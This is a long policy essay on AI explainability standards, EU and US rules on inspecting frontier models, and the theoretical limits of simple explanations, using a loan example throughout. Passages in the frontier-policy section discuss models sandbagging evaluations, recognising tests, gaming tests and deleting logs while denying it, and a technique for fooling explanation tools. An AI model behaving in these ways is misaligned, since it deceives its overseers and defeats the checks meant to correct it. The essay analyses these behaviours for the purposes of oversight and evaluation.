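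Patrick Hall, who commented on the draft for the law firm bnh.ai, asked NIST to propose ways to measure explanation accuracy. He noted that studies with human subjects take time and can be difficult for small organisations. The final report reviews several technical tests, including one by two researchers whose work Hall had recommended. Besides the deletion and scrambling tests, researchers can retrain a model without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether it performs worse. Phillips and colleagues do not choose among these tests or say what result is good enough, so an organisation can't formally fail the principle.

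They defend this flexibility by arguing that good explanations leave things out. The alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" contains almost no detail, which is right for people who need to reach shelter. This argument justifies omissions but not false reasons. A letter that gives "high debt" as the reason for an applicant's score, without showing the arithmetic, is a fair summary if debt drove the score, but it is wrong if the applicant's postcode did, however much detail it includes.

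The last principle, "knowledge limits", calls for a system to recognise cases that it wasn't designed for or can't judge reliably. A bird classifier should decline to name a species when shown an apple or a very blurry photograph. A credit model might similarly decline to score a recent immigrant whose file is unlike anything in its training data. Otherwise, the bank could send her a faithful explanation of a score that it should never have relied on. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate this property.

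### ISO and IEC definitions

ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard from 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way people can understand. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report from 2020, treats explanation as one means of building trust. It distinguishes general explanations, which people receive before using a system, from later explanations of particular results. It also defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet expectations "in a verifiable way". Verifiability is a demanding condition, but a technical report can't impose requirements.

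The most detailed text is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025). ISO/IEC published this technical specification, TS 6254, in September 2025 and sells it for 204 Swiss francs. It matches explanation methods to the aims of different groups. Developers may want to find bugs, users to decide how far to rely on a system, and providers to show that they comply with the law. The methods range from error analysis and post-hoc explanation to models that people can read directly. The specification has a short clause on evaluating explanations and an annex on their limitations. In the March 2025 draft, the annex's headings include "over-interpretation" and "excessive persuasion", so the drafters knew that a convincing explanation can mislead.

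TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. In the draft, reasons include both rationales and justifications. A rationale identifies causes that affected a decision. A justification gives grounds that would be enough for the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". Either becomes an explanation once somebody expresses it in understandable terms.

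Suppose the bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but her debt would also have been sufficient grounds for refusal. Under the draft's definitions, the bank could cite her debt, and that would still count as an explanation. Regulation B is stricter because it requires the bank to cite the factors actually scored.

The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes suggested by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is worth measuring, but an explanation can score well without being faithful. Rudin's race-based stand-in for a model that predicts reoffending would do so despite giving a false reason. But one of the draft's aims is "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons", which only a rationale can show.

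### Certificates and the presumption of conformity

The NIST and ISO/IEC documents described above are all guidance or vocabulary. A company can seek certification only against ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists controls, including documentation and information for users. The company decides which controls apply and must justify leaving any out. Another annex names transparency and explainability as an objective a company might choose.

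An outside certification body audits this management system but does not certify the bank's credit model. If the bank's procedure requires a risk officer to approve SHAP charts for each model, the auditor can ask for the approvals. If the procedure also requires the charts to pass a faithfulness test, the auditor can ask for the results. Two banks could therefore hold the same certificate even though only one has ever checked whether its explanations match its model's behavior.

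European harmonised standards could matter more because they have a legal effect. The European Commission requests such a standard from a European standards body and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the AI Act then requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may show compliance in another way, and an authority can rebut the presumption, but it would have to show why the system falls short.

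The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is the most directly relevant to Articles 13 and 14 of the Act. The Commission originally asked for the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, after long delays, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The delays helped to push back the Act's high-risk rules. The first draft to go out for public comment, also in October 2025, was prEN 18286 on quality management. JTC 21 is writing it because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

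If the standard's final wording on transparency lets a provider simply document its explanation method, a bank that does so will be presumed to meet Article 13, even if no one has tested the explanations. The presumption won't extend to the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86, because Article 40 limits it to the design requirements for high-risk systems and certain duties concerning general-purpose models.

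### A loan model with SHAP charts

Suppose the bank builds a compliance file around SHAP. The file contains a chart of the most influential inputs across 5,000 past applications, a chart for each refusal, and a page of instructions for loan officers on how to read the charts. For the applicant who scored 0.68, the chart attributes 0.24 to missed payments and 0.14 to debt.

| Provision | What the file appears to satisfy | What the bank may never have asked |
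|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 2.9 | The bank has explained and documented its model | Would the charts pass the fidelity test that the Playbook suggests? |
| IR 8312, explanation | Every refusal comes with reasons | Are the reasons any good? The principle does not concern quality |
| IR 8312, meaningful | Loan officers have instructions for reading the charts | Does the applicant understand them? |
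| IR 8312, explanation accuracy | Nothing, although shares that add up exactly may look like proof | Does the model respond to each input as the chart implies? |
| IR 8312, knowledge limits | Nothing | Was the applicant too unlike past borrowers for the model to score her? |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | The bank uses a recognised type of post-hoc method | Do the charts give a rationale or only a justification? |
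| ISO/IEC 42001 | The bank followed and recorded its own procedure | Does the procedure include a test that the charts could fail? |

The bank could begin to answer the question about accuracy just by querying its model. It could reset the applicant's missed payments to the baseline value that SHAP used and see whether her score falls to 0.40, as the calculation behind the chart implies. If the score stayed near 0.68, the chart or the software would be wrong. The bank could also retrain the model on scrambled repayment records and check that the charts change. It could repeat both tests after every update.

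A passing result would still depend on the default values the bank chose, and it would offer little protection against deliberate deception. Phillips and colleagues describe a technique for building a model that behaves normally on real files but differently on the altered copies that tools such as LIME generate. Even so, a file with these results would contain some evidence that the charts reflect the model, which the original file does not.

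### Is opacity a communication problem?

Some critics object that NIST treats opacity as a failure to communicate, and the framework's wording supports them. NIST writes that risks to interpretability "often can be addressed by communicating a description" of why a system made a prediction. It also states its assumption that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of the output. But a bank can describe only the reasons it knows. If nobody can work out how a neural network arrived at 0.68, even a clearly written letter will only give a guess.

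NIST's defenders can reply that the framework is voluntary and has to suit film recommendations as well as loan decisions. They can also point out that the Playbook warns about inaccurate explanations and that IR 8312 makes explanation accuracy a separate principle. Human decision-makers are a poor benchmark too, since Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and concluded that these explanations are largely unreliable. A loan officer's explanation that she refused an applicant because of the applicant's debt might also fail the accuracy principle.

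The criticism is fair to the framework's main text but not to NIST's guidance as a whole. It also applies more to opaque models than to simple ones such as points tables. A bank that uses a points table already knows why it refused an applicant, so most of what remains is communicating the reasons. If the model is opaque, somebody first has to find out the reasons, but the framework's main text offers the same remedy in both cases.

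NIST's framework is voluntary, but Texas law rewards companies for following it. The state's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. A company could arguably meet that condition without testing whether its explanations are accurate.

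## What do frontier AI policies say about looking inside models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Policies for these models mainly address large-scale harm, which could occur if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. An accurate explanation of a single answer would do little to rule out such harm, so policymakers have become interested in examining the models themselves.

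The US government funds interpretability research, but that research may take years to produce a usable safeguard. The European Union's code of practice for frontier developers gives evaluators access to a model's internals only where "appropriate", and never requires anyone to use interpretability methods. The code and some US state laws call for companies to deal with deception and loss of control, which tests of a model's behaviour may fail to detect.

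### The US AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood". According to the plan, technologists often can't explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict.

The plan makes three recommendations in response. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, should lead a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Control here means keeping a system acting as its operators intend, and robustness means resistance to deliberate attack. The next national AI research plan should prioritise the same three fields, and several departments should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, among other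 things.

All three recommendations are addressed to the government, so a company could release a model nobody understands without going against any of them. The plan presents interpretability mainly as a way to use AI more widely. Unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and the White House expects research breakthroughs to remove this obstacle.

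### AI Forge and its five challenges

DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched the AI Forge programme on 1 June 2026 with the AI centre at NIST. University teams will propose projects, and the programme will give them access to frontier models and computing power. In the launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA lists interpretability, control and robustness as the research areas and promises to revisit the challenges every six months.

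DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants, defines interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. This is broader than studying a model's internal computations, and two of the guide's five interpretability challenges don't depend on looking inside a model. One is how to trace a failure without access to the model's internals when the failure appears only after a long series of interactions. The other is how to evaluate AI-generated science when the system's knowledge exceeds that of the experts who check it.

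The challenge on causes is closer to what people usually mean by inspecting a model. DARPA says many current methods provide "only correlational insight". Probes share this limit. Military users need to know which mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. DARPA considers academic work on causal methods promising but still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Another challenge is to explain the behavior of agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories over many steps. Explaining one output is of limited use to an operator who wants to know why an agent took a whole sequence of actions. DARPA wants tools to reconstruct an agent's internal state and generate testable hypotheses about where it went wrong.

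DARPA states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale", because they rely on experts who analyse each system individually. Automating the explanations would reduce this work, but DARPA warns that it could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives, leading to a dangerous sense of over-trust". It therefore wants continuous checks on the explanations, so that they don't become a source of error or a means of deception.

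Funders have reason to emphasise what is missing when they call for proposals, which weakens this evidence a little. But the challenges came from a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that they reached consensus on the challenges, though not necessarily on every sentence of the guide. The companies would presumably have objected if they already had reliable, scalable methods of the kind the guide describes.

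The guide's conclusion is worded more confidently, describing interpretability as "transforming opaque models into systems whose reasoning we can audit". Someone who read only the conclusion could easily mistake this research goal for an existing capability.

### What has changed since the launch?

AI Forge has already revised its research plan. The programme's portal, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists nine challenges for a second cycle, down from the original 15. Two of the nine are on interpretability, one about predicting emerging failures and the other about establishing what caused them. The question of how to verify scientific results that exceed human expertise has moved from interpretability to a new fourth area, AI assurance. Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents no longer have their own challenges, although researchers could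 still work on them under the two remaining interpretability challenges.

The portal also calls NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation by a new name, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms.

The new assurance area covers how to justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change". This is a better question for a safety case than whether a model is interpretable in general, because a safety case also concerns a stated setting. But it is still a research question, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reports 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Each project will run for 12 months, and the budget cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million per project.

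Companies may also influence any inspection methods that come out of the programme. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page says that frontier developers who take part will be able to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. Researchers need the developers' cooperation to get access to their models. But if regulators later use these methods to inspect the same companies, an independent party will have to check that the methods can detect problems the companies would rather not find.

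### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission calls it "a voluntary tool", but a provider that doesn't sign it must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

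The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out ten commitments. The chapter never uses the word "interpretability" and uses "explainability" only once, in a list of possible sources of systemic risk that includes a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". Signatories draw on this list when they identify risks, but the Code sets no minimum level of explainability for models.

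Appendix 3.4 is the most important passage for inspection. It says signatories must give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought. Gradients measure how a model's output would respond to small internal changes, and a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Appendix 3.5 entitles independent external evaluators to the same access.

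Suppose a model answers only a few questions about cyberattacks correctly, and an evaluator suspects that it is sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on the test. From its answers alone, she may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is hiding it. With access to its activations, she could look for signs that it represents the correct answers, or alter its internal state to see whether the score rises. The Code gives her a right to this access only if it is appropriate for the evaluation.

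The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art", or more innovative methods. The provider is the first to judge what meets this definition. It could argue that behavioural tests are suitable because they are standard practice, while the evaluator could argue that the state of the art now includes internal methods and that a suspicion of sandbagging makes them necessary. The definition allows both arguments, but the provider must describe the access it gave in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can then question the choice.

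External evaluation also has exceptions. A provider doesn't need it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluators. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code contains several other references to a model's workings or written reasoning:

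| Passage | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Evaluators' access to activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought | Duty to give adequate access, but these items only "as appropriate" |
| Measure 3.5 | External evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Duty if chains of thought are available, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe; does not mention activations |
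| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring of hidden chains of thought | Example that providers must take into account |
| Measure 5.1 | Transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning; filtering of training data that might make it unfaithful | Examples of safety measures |
| Measure 7.3 | Report on the access that evaluators received | Duty |
| Measure 7.5 | Report that a model's reasoning has become harder to read | Example of relevant information |
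| Glossary, "internal validity" | Readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" | Example of how to show that a test is sound |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability or transparency | Possible source of risk |

A model's written reasoning gets more attention than its activations, probably because people can read it without special tools. To address the risk that this reasoning may be unfaithful, the Code's glossary treats it as evidence of a sound evaluation only when it is "representative" of the model's inner workings. That is the right condition, but the Code doesn't specify how to test whether it is met.

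The Code's list of evaluation methods is also almost entirely behavioural. It includes benchmarks, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it. The list is open-ended, and signatories must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations. An interpretability method could become part of that standard without a change to the text, although the AI Office and the companies may disagree about when this has happened.

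### Claims about what a model might be hiding

The Code does not require interpretability, but good interpretability methods would make some of its duties much easier to fulfil. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which may come from deception or from goals that conflict with human intentions. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, justify any decision that the risk is acceptable, and identify foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The result resembles a safety case that lists some of its defeaters.

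Behavioural tests can support this justification, but they are less convincing if a model can tell when it is being tested and change its behaviour. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Signatories must use techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception" during testing. The techniques the Code suggests include fine-tuning, prompting and better tools, but not examining the model's internals.

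Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models for deception, argues that evaluators need white-box access because a model may recognise a test without writing this in its chain of thought. It warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, which would undermine the EU Code and the state laws in California and New York. Apollo has an interest in better access for evaluators, but its argument follows from a problem that the Code and DARPA both recognise. DARPA also warns in its guide that capable agents can "game" tests when they learn that they are being tested.

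Companies could reply that the Code's test is whether the risk is acceptable, not whether a model has hidden aims. They could show that a model is too weak to cause the harm, or that it runs in a secure environment with limited permissions. They could show either without reading the model's goals from its activations. The Code also doesn't require certainty, since its required safety margin allows for evaluations that underestimate the model.

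This is a good answer for a weak or tightly confined model. It is less persuasive for a highly capable model with access to the internet and a company's computer systems, because the argument depends more on what the model will try to do. A company that claims such a model has no tendency to deceive its overseers needs evidence about situations it has not tested. Evidence from inside the model might help, but only if the method used to obtain it can reliably detect deception.

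The Code's rule on comparing models makes a more doubtful assumption, that providers have "sufficient visibility" into the architecture, capabilities and propensities of every model they developed themselves. A provider with this visibility into a "safe reference model" can avoid some duties by showing that a new model is similar to it. The US Action Plan's account of how little technologists understand suggests that building a model doesn't reveal all its tendencies, even though a developer knows the architecture and can run any test it likes. The provider must still allow a safety margin for missing information and measurement errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

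Incident reports raise a similar difficulty. After a serious incident, a signatory must provide a "root cause analysis" of the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and failed safeguards. A provider could often identify a malicious prompt or a broken filter from its logs, but it might not be able to explain why the model responded to that prompt as it did. The duty applies only to the best of the provider's knowledge, so a provider could honestly report that the internal cause is unknown.

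### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Its operative provisions don't mention interpretability, activations or chains of thought. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't specify what access they should receive.

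SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Some cases would be obvious from behaviour alone, such as an agent that deletes its own logs and then denies it, but subtler ones might not be. The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that can't detect subtle deception may have nothing to report.

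The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The law never mentions interpretability, but this rule could cover claims about it. If a company announced that it had examined its model's internals and ruled out hidden goals, while its own researchers knew that the method couldn't establish this, the statement might be unlawful. The rule would not affect a company that made no claim about internals.

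New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it doesn't require developers to use interpretability either.

Illinois's SB 315 gives auditors a role, but whether the public learns anything about a model's internals from their audits depends on what the auditors check. If they check a company's conduct against its own safety framework, and the framework promises only behavioural tests, they could find full compliance even if nobody has examined the model's activations. If the framework promises internal tests, they could confirm that the company ran them, but they would need more expertise and access to judge whether the results support the company's conclusions.

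### Who can look inside?

A developer can inspect its own model as much as its tools allow. Under the EU Code, the outside evaluators it chooses may examine activations where appropriate. Evaluators who test a model after its release are entitled to less. The relevant measure gives them access to chains of thought and a version with fewer safeguards, but does not mention activations.

The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. If it lacks the information to assess compliance, or needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model and request access through "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Source code alone would reveal little about what a model learned, because training stores this in the weights. "Technical means and tools" could also cover weights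 and activations, but a company might dispute this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers, including access to models, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Members of the public have no comparable right. They may read a published summary of a company's safety report, but they can't use it to reproduce a test on the model's internals.

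Some company leaders have nevertheless described a future in which inspection is routine. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the ultimate aim to a brain scan for AI models. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argued it was too early to require companies to run such scans, and proposed instead that they disclose how they use interpretability in their tests. Because 2027 is a research target, regulators shouldn't plan on having the tool by then. Even if Anthropic meets the target, outsiders will need a way to check its results.

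Summaries of a policy can easily lose such qualifications. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares AI companies, describes the Code as giving external evaluators adequate access, with activations and gradients as examples, but omits the words "as appropriate". The omission turns conditional access into something closer to a standard entitlement. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, so this is not a company exaggerating its own compliance.

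Together, the policies give some impression that models can be inspected, mostly by developers and the evaluators they admit. The EU Code contributes by listing activations alongside ordinary test materials and by assuming that developers have sufficient visibility into their own models. The conclusion of DARPA's guide also gives this impression, although the body of the guide contains one of the clearest official accounts of why the methods aren't ready. The state laws contribute much less because they promise nothing about internals. One imprecise summary is weak evidence that readers have been misled, and it doesn't show that officials treat compliance with any of these policies as proof that someone has successfully inspected a model.

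## Can a simple explanation be true to a complex model?

Researchers will probably build better tools for explaining AI models, but a mathematical proof shows that no tool can turn every complex model into a simple one that behaves identically. The proof only covers explanations that try to reproduce everything a model does, so it doesn't show that regulators are asking for the impossible, as some writers conclude. A short statement about a complex model can still be true, and a bank can often choose a lending model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

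### How to measure simplicity

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f that turns each input into an output. An explanation is a second function, g, that takes the same inputs and is meant to give the same outputs. If the bank's model combines hundreds of decision trees, g might be a list of five rules that produces its own score for each applicant.

Rao measures the simplicity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f for every input. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include a translator. K depends on what a model does, not on the size of its file. If a network with a billion weights had learned only to refuse everyone with two missed payments, its K would be tiny, because one line of code could do the same job.

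A short program isn't always readable. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of π, but nobody can work out the last digit just by reading them. Still, an explanation has to be fairly short to be readable, because nobody can take in thousands of pages.

Suppose a person can take in at most k bits. Rao writes I_k for the set of all functions with K(g) ≤ k, which are the explanations that fit within this limit. The least error that any of them can achieve is

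ε_f(k) = min { E(f, g) : g in I_k },

where E(f, g) is the error of explanation g. This error compares only outputs, so an explanation with zero error could still give the wrong reasons. Rao considers both the average error over the inputs that occur and the largest error on any input. These can be very different. If recent immigrants make up 2% of applicants, and the five rules give the wrong decision for all of them and the right one for everybody else, the average error is only 2%. An immigrant who relies on the rules will be misled every time.

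### The complexity gap

Rao's central result, the complexity gap theorem, has a short proof:

1. Take a model f and an explanation g that fits in k bits, where k is less than K(f).
2. Suppose that g gives the same output as f on every input.
3. Then g and f are the same function, so the program that computes g in at most k bits also computes f.
4. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and k is less than K(f). This is a contradiction, so g must differ from f on at least one input.

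This is the formal version of Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would make the original model redundant.

The proof applies only to models with K(f) greater than k. A counting argument shows that this includes almost every possible function if there are enough inputs. There are 2^k strings of k zeros and ones, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 possible programs at most k bits long, and each computes at most one function. If the bank asks n yes/no questions, applicants can answer in 2^n ways. A model can approve or refuse each set of answers, so there are 2^(2^n) possible models.

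Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1024 possible models that give a yes-or-no output for each set. Explanations of up to 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, could exactly describe fewer than one in eight million of these models.

### The "regulatory impossibility theorem"

Under Rao's "regulatory impossibility theorem," no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. If developers can build any model they like, models can become more complex without limit, while the amount a person can take in stays the same. Beyond some point, every readable explanation will differ from the model somewhere. Regulators can then restrict how complex models may be, tolerate some error, or accept that people won't understand some models. Rao recommends tiers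 that permit less error for riskier uses.

The proof has a weak step. The complexity gap guarantees a difference on at least one input, but not that the difference is large. Rao's lower bound on the largest error is just the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is 0.01 if the bank rounds its scores to two decimal places. Rao then asserts that the bound exceeds any negligible error once a model is complex enough, but the bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

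As a counterexample, suppose the bank starts with a points table and tosses a coin for each possible applicant to decide whether to add 0.01 to the score. With enough possible applicants, the resulting model would have an enormous K, but the original points table would still match the model's scores to within 0.01.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. If the law permits every model, some models will have no short and accurate explanation. Random functions are the clearest case. Rao's calculation supports the claim that an explanation of a random yes/no function will almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if its length is at most about 18% of the full table of answers. The paper overstates this by extending the claim to any explanation that isn't nearly as long as the table. Storing 60% of the table and answering "no" to everything else would get about half of the remaining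 40% wrong, an error of 20%.

### Which explanations does the theorem rule out?

Useful models work because the world has regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. Rao nevertheless warns that accurate explanations of financial models would grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The calculation divides applicants into cells and records one score for each cell, so ten inputs with ten ranges each produce ten billion cells. This method works for any sufficiently smooth model, but many models can be described with far fewer entries. A points table for the same inputs has only 100. Rao also shows that explanations can be much shorter when real data vary in only a few independent ways.

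Explaining one decision can be easier still, because the explanation only has to match the model for similar applicants. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.01 for every €100 of debt. Then "the score is 0.68" is accurate to within 0.02 for anyone whose file differs only by up to €200 of debt. This counts as a short and accurate local explanation under Rao's definition, but it gives the applicant no reason for her score. Rao claims that local explanations stay short even over wider ranges, but the proof assumes that a program can look up the right score for each small region without storing those scores.

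Most explanations that applicants receive don't try to predict the model's output for other people. "The bank would have approved you if you had owed €2,000 less" describes one change to one file, and the bank can check it by running the model once. "More debt never improves your score" can be exactly true of a very complex model if its developer built in that constraint. Both statements can be true even though they leave out almost everything about the model.

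The theorem therefore doesn't show that current laws are impossible to satisfy. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. Neither law requires a simple copy of the model. Rao says only that the Act's requirements for transparency and accuracy are "possibly contradictory". But a law that required "full explainability" and allowed no error would be impossible to satisfy for a complex enough model.

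*The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about AI assurance, argues that several governance frameworks assume powerful systems can provide faithful and understandable explanations. But one of its examples is guidance from medical-device regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain, who ask for an account of how a model reaches its outputs only "when this information is available and easily understood".

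### Stating the error and the range of inputs

Rao's argument does show that the claim "this explanation matches the model" is incomplete unless it states how large the error is and for which inputs. *The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. A simple explanation might differ from the model only on combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce. Its average error over real patients would then be zero, and doctors would lose nothing by relying on it. Rao states a lemma to the contrary, but it fails when some inputs never occur.

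The bank could make this kind of claim about its five rules. It might report that, for applications received between January and June, the rules came within 0.05 of the model's score for 97% of applicants, and that the largest gap was 0.21. It should also say who the other 3% were, in case they have something in common. An auditor with access to the model and the files could repeat the calculation. If the bank later started lending to students, it would have to measure the error again.

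A simplified version of a model can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close brackets in the right order. They then simplified the part of each model that selects which earlier bracket to match, reducing its internal representations to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably.

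Anyone who relied on that simplified version would have underestimated the original. A different simplification would have led them to overestimate it, because it performed slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were wider for some kinds of prediction, and they suspect that tasks requiring exact rules are the most affected.

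However, interpretations can sometimes predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained on bracket strings. The researchers could use the models' internal activity on familiar strings to predict how they would treat unfamiliar ones. This sometimes worked even when the internal pattern didn't produce the behaviour, so a pattern can be a useful warning sign without being a cause. But the task was artificial, and the researchers had hundreds of similar models to compare, whereas an inspector would usually have only one.

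*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, recommends testing interpretations on inputs altered to leave the supposed mechanism working but remove the shortcuts that could imitate it. If the bank explains that the model relies on debt and not on postcode, it could test that explanation on files in which debt no longer varies with postcode. The paper also cites evidence that common measures of faithfulness can mislead on unfamiliar inputs.

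### Models that people can read directly

A bank can avoid the trade-off between a simple explanation and an accurate one by using a simple model. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation matches the model's behavior on every input. Rudin recommends this approach for high-stakes decisions.

One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative rule that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The CORELS rule may still be unfair, but a defendant can read it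 and see that it treats young men differently from young women, and his lawyer can object.

Simple models also make mistakes easier to find. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistyped 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain at least one error. In a project she describes to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models exposed problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

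Researchers disagree about how much less accurate readable models are. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, takes the traditional view that simple models often have relatively low accuracy, "particularly on complex tasks". *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews evidence more favourable to readable models. In 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only by a limited amount. A study of public-policy uses found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

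The loss can be large on some data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score from 0 to 1. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat both ordinary decision trees and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, on all seven. It led the better of the two by 0.015 to 0.19. The researchers' own method, which they also class as fully interpretable, reduced the largest gap to 0.004. However, they were testing a method they had designed, and because it uses a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to check what its learned features mean.

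The choice of readable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them across 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, one method did slightly better overall, but most of the others had no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. A bank that tries one readable model and finds it less accurate therefore hasn't shown that readability requires giving up accuracy, because another readable model may do better. Trying several takes more computing, and one method that searches for small, accurate trees took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree. But the benchmark allowed at most five minutes of training per method, so this would rarely be a serious obstacle for a bank.

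Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The milder rule suits the mixed evidence better, because each organisation would have to measure how much accuracy a readable model loses instead of assuming it. Someone would still have to check that the organisation had seriously tried to build a readable model.

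### Why language models are different

This option isn't currently available for large language models. A points table needs a list of inputs with stable meanings, such as debt and income. Text has no ready-made list of this kind, because a word's meaning changes with the words around it.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, offer a more general reason. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

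prediction cost + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output.

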